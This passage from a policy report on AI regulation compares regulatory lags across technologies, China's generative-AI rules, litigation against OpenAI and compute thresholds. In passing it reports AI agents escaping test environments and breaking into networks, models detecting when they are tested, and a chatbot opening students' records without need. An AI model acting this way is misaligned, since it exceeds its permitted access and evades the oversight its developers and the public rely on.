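| Ozone-destroying chemicals, worldwide | Jun 1974 | 1977 | 1983 | Sep 1987 | Jul 1989 | 15 years |
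| Aviation safety, US | Sep 1908 | By 1922 | Dec 1925 | May 1926 | Dec 1926 | 18 years |
| Car design, US | Sep 1899 | 1956 | Mar 1966 | Sep 1966 | Jan 1968 | 68 years |

The rules that followed ChatGPT are among the fastest on the list. Even the EU took no longer to respond than American health officials did with recombinant DNA, a case that people often cite as a model of foresight. Governments therefore don't seem unusually slow with AI, but the technology is changing unusually fast. Cars changed slowly enough that a driver from 1950 could have handled a 1968 model without much instruction. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the time horizon of AI agents would grow about fourfold even in the eight and a half months that China took to respond.

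The start dates are the weakest part of the table. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot built for emotional conversation, in China in 2014, but nobody knows when such a product first harmed someone. Medicines killed people long before 1932. Moving the start date by a few years hardly matters for cars, but it changes the AI results considerably. Counting from GPT-3's release in 2020, for example, would make China's lag on generative AI more than three years.

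### China's rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, finished its rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The rules covered text as well as images and video, so on paper China already regulated chatbots. But officials had written them with deepfakes in mind, as Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The labels the rules required can warn viewers about a fake video but do much less about a chatbot's factual errors. The rules also left out services that run offline.

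China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data and their models' output were "true and accurate", which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. Chinese scholars and companies debated the draft openly, and the final version in July was much less restrictive. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, providers now had to take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data, and six other agencies joined the regulator in issuing the rules. The rules took effect on 15 August.

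The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information and handle complaints. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and an entry in a government register of algorithms. Research that the public can't use is exempt, so the measures would mostly not apply to an agent that escaped during internal testing.

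China has kept adding rules of this kind. The dates below come mainly from Sheehan, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Subject | Draft | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Aug 2021 | Mar 2022 | Register algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations |
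| Deep synthesis | Jan 2022 | Jan 2023 | Label synthetic content, check users' real names |
| Generative AI | Apr 2023 | Aug 2023 | Govern training data, moderate content, assess security |
| Labelling | Sep 2024 | Sep 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Ethics review | – | Mar 2026 | Set up ethics committees, get outside review of some high-risk work |
| AI companions | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 | Protect minors, discourage dependence, assess safety |

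Each rule with a draft date in the table took effect within a year of that date. The labelling rules also came with a mandatory technical standard, while the EU's high-risk duties were delayed for lack of such standards. According to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), online platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn viewers even about content they only suspect is synthetic. A user can ask for an unlabelled copy, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

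The companion rules forbid companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users how long they have been talking. They must also step in when someone seems likely to attempt suicide. The maximum fine under these rules is about $30,000, so the power to suspend a service is probably the stronger threat.

Chinese officials have recently put more effort into enforcement. In April 2026 the internet regulator began a national campaign against companies that had skipped registration or labelling, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints. *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that in September the regulator published a batch of cases, including some about AI labelling and businesses that resell access to large models.

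China seems to have acted less quickly on the dangers that most worry the safety-first camp. Its 2023 measures deal mainly with content, data and consumers, while the EU's rules require developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them. China's closest equivalent is probably the 2026 ethics review, which may require outside experts to examine highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. China's national AI safety framework isn't binding.

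### Why China was fast

Most of the work on deepfakes came before anyone published a draft. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) describes how concern about face-swap videos moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, while officials tried stopgap measures and asked technical organisations to study the options. Officials could reuse much of this work when ChatGPT appeared.

Officials could also reuse the algorithm register they had created for recommendation systems. Sheehan compares it to scaffolding, because each new rule can require an entry without setting up another disclosure system. The rules are narrow, so officials can issue another when one has a gap. One agency drafts the rules and then brings in other ministries to sign them, without involving the national legislature.

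When China involves its legislature, it isn't obviously faster than Europe. Its cabinet announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a general AI law. The law appeared in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 found no official draft. The EU took 38 months to get its AI Act from proposal to final text, and China has gone longer than that since the cabinet's announcement without publishing a proposal. China may have decided that its narrow rules are enough.

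The speed had a political downside. The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023) points out that Beijing can move fast because it can impose broad restrictions unchallenged. Under the deep synthesis rules, content must "adhere to the correct political direction", a phrase that is quick to draft and lets officials decide later what it means. A company can ask a Chinese court to review a penalty, but not to strike down the ministry's rule behind it. People can criticise technical details, and the changes to the 2023 draft show that such criticism can work, but nobody in that debate could safely have argued against political censorship.

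Regulating quickly also caused some ordinary administrative problems. Companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, and officials at early meetings about the register reportedly understood little of the technology.

A democracy could copy some of China's methods, such as a reusable register and a series of narrow rules, without censorship or one-party government. Bypassing the legislature would be harder, but a legislature can let an agency write detailed rules, as the US Congress did long ago for aircraft and medicines.

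### Five older cases

Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash in September 1908, but the US Congress didn't pass the first federal aviation safety law, the Air Commerce Act, until 1926. It acted partly because manufacturers wanted the law. They thought flying would never become a large business if the public considered it unsafe. Later regulation came in response to disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard, and after further collisions Congress created the forerunner of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958.

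An existing agency can move much faster. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. But this was more than four months after the first crash, and many other countries had already grounded the plane.

In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought stronger powers over medicines. It couldn't ban products such as Radithor, a radium tonic that had killed a well-known industrialist the year before. A bill to strengthen its powers had been in Congress for more than four years when, in the autumn of 1937, a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing whether it was safe. More than 100 people died. Congress passed the law the following June and added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before they sell it. The case fits Chatham House's advice to prepare AI proposals before a crisis.

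Cars killed far more people, but mostly one or two at a time. By the mid-1960s around 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Manufacturers blamed the drivers, but Ralph Nader blamed the design of the cars in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). In March 1966 General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed a safety law within six months. The industry had only four large American manufacturers, which made enforcement easier but hadn't made Congress act any sooner, since a few large companies are easy to inspect but also good at lobbying.

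Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to pause certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The NIH didn't need a new law to do this because it already funded much of the research.

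But those guidelines bound only researchers who depended on federal money. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to cover private companies but passed none. The federal lag therefore continued past 1976 for privately funded companies, which are the closer comparison with a frontier laboratory.

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once widely used in spray cans and refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Countries then spent a decade on research and inconclusive talks. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the protocol 28 months later. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits, partly because it expected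 to sell substitutes.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before researchers announced the results of the flights that firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs. They had enough agreement to act without proof, though people often cite the protocol as a case of settled science leading to action.

### Cases that are missing from the table

These ten cases can't establish how long a government normally takes to regulate, because they are famous partly for having ended in a rule. The table can't include harms that no government has regulated yet, and leaving them out makes governments look quicker than they are. Some harms were regulated only after decades. Workers making leaded petrol died of poisoning in 1924, for example, and the United States banned the fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

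The table also doesn't show whether a rule was any good. China's deep synthesis rules came in time for deepfakes but were inadequate for chatbots within a week. Its first draft of rules on generative AI would have been impossible to comply with if it had become law unchanged. The NIH began to relax its DNA guidelines within three years, as scientists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. It could do so quickly because they were only guidelines, whereas a statute passed in 1977 might have lasted much longer.

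Drug regulation is a more disputed example. In October 1962, eleven months after doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. His critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. A 1938 law had already helped keep thalidomide off the American market by letting an FDA reviewer refuse to approve it until the company supplied better evidence of safety.

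### What European experts expected

A survey can show what informed people expect of AI regulation, though neither surveys nor historical cases can show how it will turn out. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a method of questioning experts in rounds to find out where they disagree. They invited 203 specialists in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. Most worked for EU institutions, universities, think tanks or campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

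In the first round, 22 respondents rated how likely it was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Ten thought this likely, eight thought it very likely, and four were neutral. The paper reports the combined share for likely and very likely as 81%. Nearly all respondents also considered the outcome undesirable.

This percentage is weaker evidence than it appears. Only about one in seven people invited took part, and those who think governments are falling behind may have been more willing to respond. The question also sets a low bar, since a government could leave gaps and still prevent most serious harm. One respondent objected to the premise, arguing that law sets out the values that new technology has to meet, "not the other way around".

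The second round is more useful for deciding what to do. Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act from going out of date, and respondents ranked enough money and staff for enforcement first, ahead of how the law defines AI or sorts systems by risk. Twelve of the 18 who answered called those resources very important. The panel included few people from industry, so it may have trusted regulators more than a balanced panel would, but companies also benefit from regulators who can answer their questions.

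### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, and some of them have asked for regulation, much as aircraft manufacturers did in the 1920s. But nearly all are in two rival countries, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

Substitutes are much harder to find for AI models than for coolants. DuPont could replace one coolant with another, but a laboratory that gives up a more capable model can offer only its older ones while its competitors carry on. Safer models would be a substitute only if they were equally capable.

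Scientists only partly agree on the dangers of AI. The Montreal Protocol suggests that governments can regulate without certainty, but its negotiators could count the tonnes of CFCs that each country produced, and there is no comparable unit for measuring the danger of AI.

Some governments already have an agency that can regulate AI. China's internet regulator and the EU's AI Office can enforce rules on developers, but the American testing centre can't order a dangerous model out of use the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

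The incidents of summer 2026 came closest to the kind of disaster that triggers regulation, but they caused far less harm than the poisonings of 1937 or the collision over the Grand Canyon. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, hopes that regulators can learn from smaller failures. August audits AI systems and found a university chatbot that had been opening students' personal records unnecessarily. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record, and nobody had told them to. August wants developers to register frontier models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and let independent auditors into their test environments, none of which would require anyone to slow down.

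Waiting for a disaster before regulating also depends on people being able to contain it. In 1937 FDA inspectors traced the poisonous medicine from shop to shop and recovered most of what patients hadn't drunk. They could do that because the company had made only 240 gallons. Nobody could collect every copy of a dangerous AI model after its weights had spread across the internet.

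## The case for letting law lag

Some people don't want law to catch up with AI, at least not quickly. They argue that general legal principles already cover most of the harm AI can do, and that legislators will write better rules if they wait. Most of them belong to the innovation-first camp, but someone who fears an AI disaster can accept much of their argument.

### General law instead of AI law

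Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, defends general law in *Law Proofing the Future*. He means tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, along with contract law, criminal law and the constitutional protection of people and property. Nobody wrote these laws with AI in mind, which Dickinson considers a strength. "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm," he writes. He applies this reasoning to deepfakes, defamation by chatbots and injuries from AI systems.

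Negligence law shows how an old rule can keep up. It requires a company to take reasonable care, which depends on what people know at the time and what precautions they could take. Once most laboratories run their hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet, a court can treat a laboratory that doesn't as careless, without new legislation. A statute that required one particular kind of isolation would still require it after someone invented a better one.

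Dickinson has much less faith in legislators. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that they can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write detailed rules well. He also thinks people respond to new technology predictably, first marvelling at it, then fearing it, then regulating it. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it began to worry about its own authority. Comic books, radio and video games later caused similar alarm.

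These examples support the argument well, but they may be too selective. People also feared aeroplanes and untested medicines, and they were right to. Past false alarms can't show whether fear of AI is another one. Dickinson doesn't rule out new law, but he wants it to be rare, modest and general.

### What hurried rules cost

A 2024 Mississippi law illustrates Dickinson's warning about incumbents. It requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it didn't have the means to comply. The law may have helped the largest platforms even if they had no part in writing it.

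Large companies can also want regulation for reasons other than hurting competitors. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that Meta supports a federal law on children's apps mainly to reduce its own legal risk, because complying with one federal law is easier than complying with many state laws and fighting court cases. On this account, a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is good, but it doesn't prove that the company is trying to hurt competitors. The frontier laws in California and New York avoid most of the Mississippi problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties. That exemption also covers small companies with dangerous models.

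Dickinson's case study of a rule that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hacking. The Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization", but doesn't define the phrase. Prosecutors later tried to use the Act against people who had merely broken a website's terms of service, and the Supreme Court didn't narrow it until 2021. The example is slightly awkward for Dickinson because the trouble came from broad wording, which he admires in general law. Broad wording lets ambitious prosecutors, as well as judges, adapt a rule to new facts.

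Agencies could in principle update their rules more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But American rulemaking involves so many procedural steps and legal risks that, according to Dickinson, agencies often avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement instead. The public then has less say in the rules and a harder time finding out what they are.

The evidence on delayed benefits comes mostly from other fields. Besides Peltzman's disputed estimate for new medicines, a 2022 study by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and roughly halved the number of new ones. The estimate doesn't put a value on the privacy that users gained. The law also covers almost every business, while a duty to test frontier models would fall on a few very rich companies.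 A month of testing would delay a model's benefits by about a month, which could still matter a lot if the model were good at finding cures.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Rinehart thinks people misread the pacing problem when they treat every gap between technology and law as something to close. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that can build a factory now or next year has such an option, which is valuable because the company will know more about demand next year. If it builds now, it gives up the chance to decide with that knowledge. Similarly, a regulator who passes a rule today gives up the chance to write a better one, or none, after learning more.

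A small example shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose a rule costs society 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. The danger has a 20% chance of being real, and in a year everyone will know whether it is. Never regulating would cost 20 on average, so passing the rule now for 10 looks like the sensible choice.

But legislators could also wait a year. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, they pay nothing. If it is real, there is some chance *q* that the loss strikes during the year and costs 100. Otherwise they pass the rule in time and pay 10. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

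0.2 × (100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)) = 2 + 18*q*

Waiting costs less than 10 as long as *q* is below about 44%. If *q* is 10%, it costs only 3.8, so a legislature that rushed would waste more than half its money. But the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 44% |
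| The danger has a 10% chance of being real | 100% |
| The year has only an even chance of revealing the answer | 22% |
| The rule costs 30 if it comes a year later | 29% |
| Repeal recovers 6 of the 10 if the danger is imaginary | 18% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 4% |

A sceptic who puts the danger at 10% or less should always wait, which explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. The third row assumes that legislators pass the rule even if they learn nothing. The fourth reflects Collingridge's worry that a technology is harder to control later.

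Irreversible harm weakens the case for waiting the most. Although a rule can be hard to undo, a catastrophe is harder to undo than any statute. If legislators can repeal a mistaken rule but nobody can reverse the loss, passing the rule keeps their options open. A very large loss also weakens the case for waiting. If the loss is 1,000, even a 5% chance of disaster during the year is too high to justify waiting.

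Sudden harm also weakens the case for delay, because it gives little warning and leaves no time to respond. Suppose instead that the loss of 100 comes gradually, at 10 a year for ten years. If the danger is real, a year's delay costs 10 in harm and then 10 for the rule, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 20, or 4. That is still well below the expected cost of acting now, even though a real danger would begin to do harm immediately.

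The example also assumes that the rule works as soon as legislators pass it. If the rule takes three years to become enforceable, passing it a year later leaves people unprotected in the fourth year from now. AI agents may be far more capable by then, so an estimate of *q* based on today's models could be much too optimistic.

An option to act later is also worthless to someone who can't use it. A company can usually build its factory next year, but Congress may be as divided then as it is now. Legislators who want to wait responsibly would draft the bill and train the staff in the meantime, and they would need a way to learn from the wait. Rinehart says that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention", and that any rules on such risks should be federal. Detection requires somebody to test models and report incidents, which companies may not do reliably unless a law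 makes them. His argument therefore supports a disclosure law. He made it in February 2025, and the incidents of summer 2026 have since supplied some of the information he wanted to wait for.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Rinehart also doubts that law lags as far behind as people think. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, in addition to product recalls, consumer protection and many court cases. California has now tried applying this kind of law to a frontier developer.

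California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after Hugging Face announced the July break-in and less than one of METR's 131-day doubling times. The suit rests on two general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which dates from 1872, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. SB 53, which legislators wrote specifically for frontier models, hadn't even required OpenAI to report the break-in. The suit is therefore a strong example in support of Dickinson's view.

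Attorney General Bonta said that new or fast-changing technology doesn't put its makers "above the law" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He compared AI models with cars and toys, whose makers can't test dangerous designs without safeguards.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could break into networks and behaved unpredictably, and that it deliberately tested them without the safeguards of its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. A voluntary promise can thus acquire legal force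 once a company makes it to the public, though a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception.

Xinhua reports that the state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. Because nobody can know in advance how a court would count, the penalty is a poor guide for a company deciding how much to spend on security.

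The court order could matter more because it might require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, but a judge would then have to decide what proper isolation is. Legislators can't answer that technical question either, and a judge has fewer expert staff than the EU's AI Office. An order against OpenAI also wouldn't bind Anthropic or Google, though their lawyers would certainly take note of it.

The suit is also limited because a court needs facts. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Whoever is right, investigators couldn't demand the records until after an attack, and a victim who never notices an intruder can't sue.

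### How long courts take

Lawsuits are quick to file but often slow to finish. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 for training its models on copyrighted books, and the *New York Times* sued that December. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. By November 2026 the judge had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups but still hadn't ruled on that defence (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Authors Guild had by then waited about 38 months, as long as the EU took to get its AI Act from proposal to final text, and an appeal could add years.

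Lawsuits over harm to users have also moved slowly. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge grouped twelve cases against the company in February 2026 and paused them until they had a trial judge. In December the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

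General law also has gaps. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. But courts have usually treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability covers a chatbot, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Negligence claims don't depend on that question, but families must still prove that the chatbot caused the harm. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

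General law can also produce a patchwork. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, and eight more states followed on 14 October with suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. The courts may well disagree, and a company can't read their rulings in advance as it could a statute. Someone who objects to fifty different AI laws should find this at least as worrying.

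Slow cases can still change what companies do. Federal courts combined the lawsuits over social media's effects on children in 2022 and scheduled the first trials for 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Meta reached a major settlement with states that August. But a four-year wait is much easier to accept if the product stays roughly the same. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the chatbot deaths, came out in 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since.

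The history of cars, which Bonta uses as a comparison, suggests that lawsuits alone may not be enough. In 1916, New York's highest court opened the way for injured drivers to sue manufacturers directly, and other states followed. But road deaths were still high when Congress regulated car design half a century later.

### Which risks can wait

The case for letting law lag is strongest for harms that are frequent, limited and easy to notice, and that a victim can trace to a company with money. Examples include bad tax advice, defamation and copyright infringement. In these areas, a detailed statute could easily do more harm than a few years of lawsuits. Legislators can learn from early cases what the problem is, compensation can repair much of the damage, and slow adoption of AI limits the number of victims in the meantime.

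The safety-first argument fits harms that are sudden, irreversible or too large for any company to pay for. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the developer would go bankrupt long before it could compensate the survivors. The same is true of agents that escape permanently. For these risks, waiting becomes the worse choice at a *q* far below 44%.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. The Hugging Face break-in did little harm, and a legislature that had waited for it would have learned a lot, but the next attack might hit a hospital.

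The deaths of chatbot users are difficult in another way, because waiting harms some people and benefits others. Each death is irreversible for the family, but the deaths happen one at a time, so legislators can learn from the early cases and write better rules for everyone else. An average like 3.8 doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits. Compensation would make waiting fairer to the families, but they would receive it only if the courts decide that OpenAI owes it to them.

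A legislature can treat different risks from the same AI model differently. It can leave bad tax advice to the courts and require tests before release to check whether the model can help with a pathogen.

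## Rules designed to be updated quickly

A law that requires tests before release can go out of date, for instance if it uses a fixed numerical threshold to determine which models must be tested or lists the specific tests. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting someone else change the details or by deciding in advance what happens when the technology changes.

| Method | Who changes the rule | What prompts a change | Time needed | How it tends to fail |
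|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | Regulator | Cheaper training, or a scheduled review | Months | The regulator leaves the old number in place |
| Soft law | Whoever wrote it | The writers' own judgement | Months to several years | Nobody enforces it |
| Capability trigger | Nobody, since the duty is already in the law | A test result | Weeks | The test misses the capability |
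| Sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date | Legislature | The date | Fixed in the law | A divided legislature lets a good rule lapse |
| Default rule, which applies if an agency misses a deadline | Agency, until the deadline | The missed deadline | None | The default is too weak, or the legislature cancels it |
| Licensed auditors | Auditors, under a regulator's supervision | New risks or better tests | Weeks to months | Auditors please the companies that pay them |

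### Compute thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the stricter duties, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written before the duties applied, calls this the most concrete of several ways to identify such models under the AI Act. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they should know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. They have two weeks to notify the AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

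But training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then, and the AI Office's safety team has 38 people.

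Fixed computation thresholds can also become too high, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Two years from now, matching a model trained today with 10^25 operations would take about 10^24 operations at the low end of that range and less than 3 × 10^21 at the high end. A threshold therefore has to fall over time if it is meant to cover models with a dangerous capability, but rise if it is meant to cover only the leading models.

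The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the stalled bill by Trahan and Obernolte, serves the second aim. It lets a Commerce Department official raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The official must review the threshold at least every two years, and a new one takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the threshold could exempt developers whose models are no longer exceptional, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

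Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. By their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a new model whose training run matched today's largest would be exempt in about 17 months, even though it would be just as dangerous.

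Models also gain from extra computation when they answer a question, but none of the regimes reviewed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) counts this run-time computation. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works through many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many of these techniques stop helping after a while, which limits the loophole, and suggests adding a second, lower threshold. But a developer can't give a regulator a single figure for run-time computation, because the same model may answer one customer in seconds and work all night for another.

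Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls where people use the models. Cloud companies already sell the technical basis for 15 of the 20 controls Ansari rated, but none of the 20 would hold up against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself.

The EU can change its threshold fairly quickly. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which fills in or updates details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 97*. Under the article itself, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months.

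So far the Commission hasn't used this power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to, but that it had made no commitment by April 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July. Developers do benefit from stable rules, since they plan training runs well ahead. An automatic yearly adjustment would be predictable and wouldn't depend on the Commission's initiative, but nobody knows how large it should be, since estimates range from 3 to 60.

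### Soft law

Gary Marchant, who set out the pacing problem in 2011, thinks soft law is the best available response to it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls discussions 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote. Soft-law measures such as guidelines and private standards can apply across borders, and whoever writes them can drop the ones that don't work.

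Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to enforce them. The more effective programmes relied on outsiders for enforcement. Leading journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts can hold it liable for the damage.

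These methods fit frontier AI less well. A laboratory can sell a model without publishing a paper about it. Marchant concedes that guidelines work best when companies gain by following them, and that some AI guidelines would cost companies money. The EU's code of practice avoids part of this problem because it is backed by binding duties.

Soft law can also be slow. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC took four to five years to develop their AI risk management standard, which Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered far too long. The EU's code took less than a year. Having a small group of drafters and a deadline probably affects speed more than whether the result is binding.

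Voluntary standards sometimes become law, as they did in California. CSIS found that state bills mirroring industry practice passed, while the strictest failed. Soft law may therefore make legislation easier to pass, but it also lets companies influence how much it requires.

### Duties triggered by a capability

A legislature can avoid guessing which numerical threshold will matter by tying a duty to what a model can do. Companies' safety frameworks often contain such "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before release. Under EU law, the Commission can similarly place a model under the stricter duties because of its capabilities, whatever its training computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

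A rule triggered by a capability test can take effect as soon as the test is done, because nobody has to amend the law. But it depends entirely on the test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Lawmakers also have to specify what happens when a result is unclear. When companies got unclear results on biological weapons in 2025, they chose to add safeguards. A law could require safeguards unless the developer shows that its model lacks the capability. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also burden some harmless ones.

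Someone also has to choose the capability in advance. Companies choose their own in their frameworks. Governments promised in Seoul to agree on common ones but never did.

### Expiry dates, reviews and defaults

A sunset clause makes a legislature reconsider a rule by ending it on a set date. This appeals to people who fear that bad rules will become permanent. But in the US Senate, renewing a law usually takes the same 60 votes as passing one, so a minority could end a good rule by refusing to renew it. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft instead put the expiry date on its three-year block on state laws, so the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted.

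Review clauses require officials to reconsider a rule but leave it in force meanwhile. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reviews of its minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. Models would change a good deal between reviews, and a review can produce a report without altering the rule.

Deadlines put more pressure on an agency if missing them has consequences. Congress used this approach for hazardous waste in 1984, after losing patience with the Environmental Protection Agency. It set a series of deadlines for the agency to specify how companies must treat different wastes before burying them. If the agency had no standard for a waste by the last deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer bury that waste. The agency issued its final batch of standards in time. Waste companies had little reason to stall, because a ban would have been worse for them than almost any standard.

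Kornbluh wants an AI agency to work under the same kind of deadlines and defaults. The FRONTIER Act has deadlines but no defaults. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, but the largest developers don't need a licensed auditor until a year after the department first licenses one that can take on the work. If the department never licensed anyone, that duty would never begin. The EU had a similar problem with its high-risk rules, and legislators postponed the duties because standards were missing.

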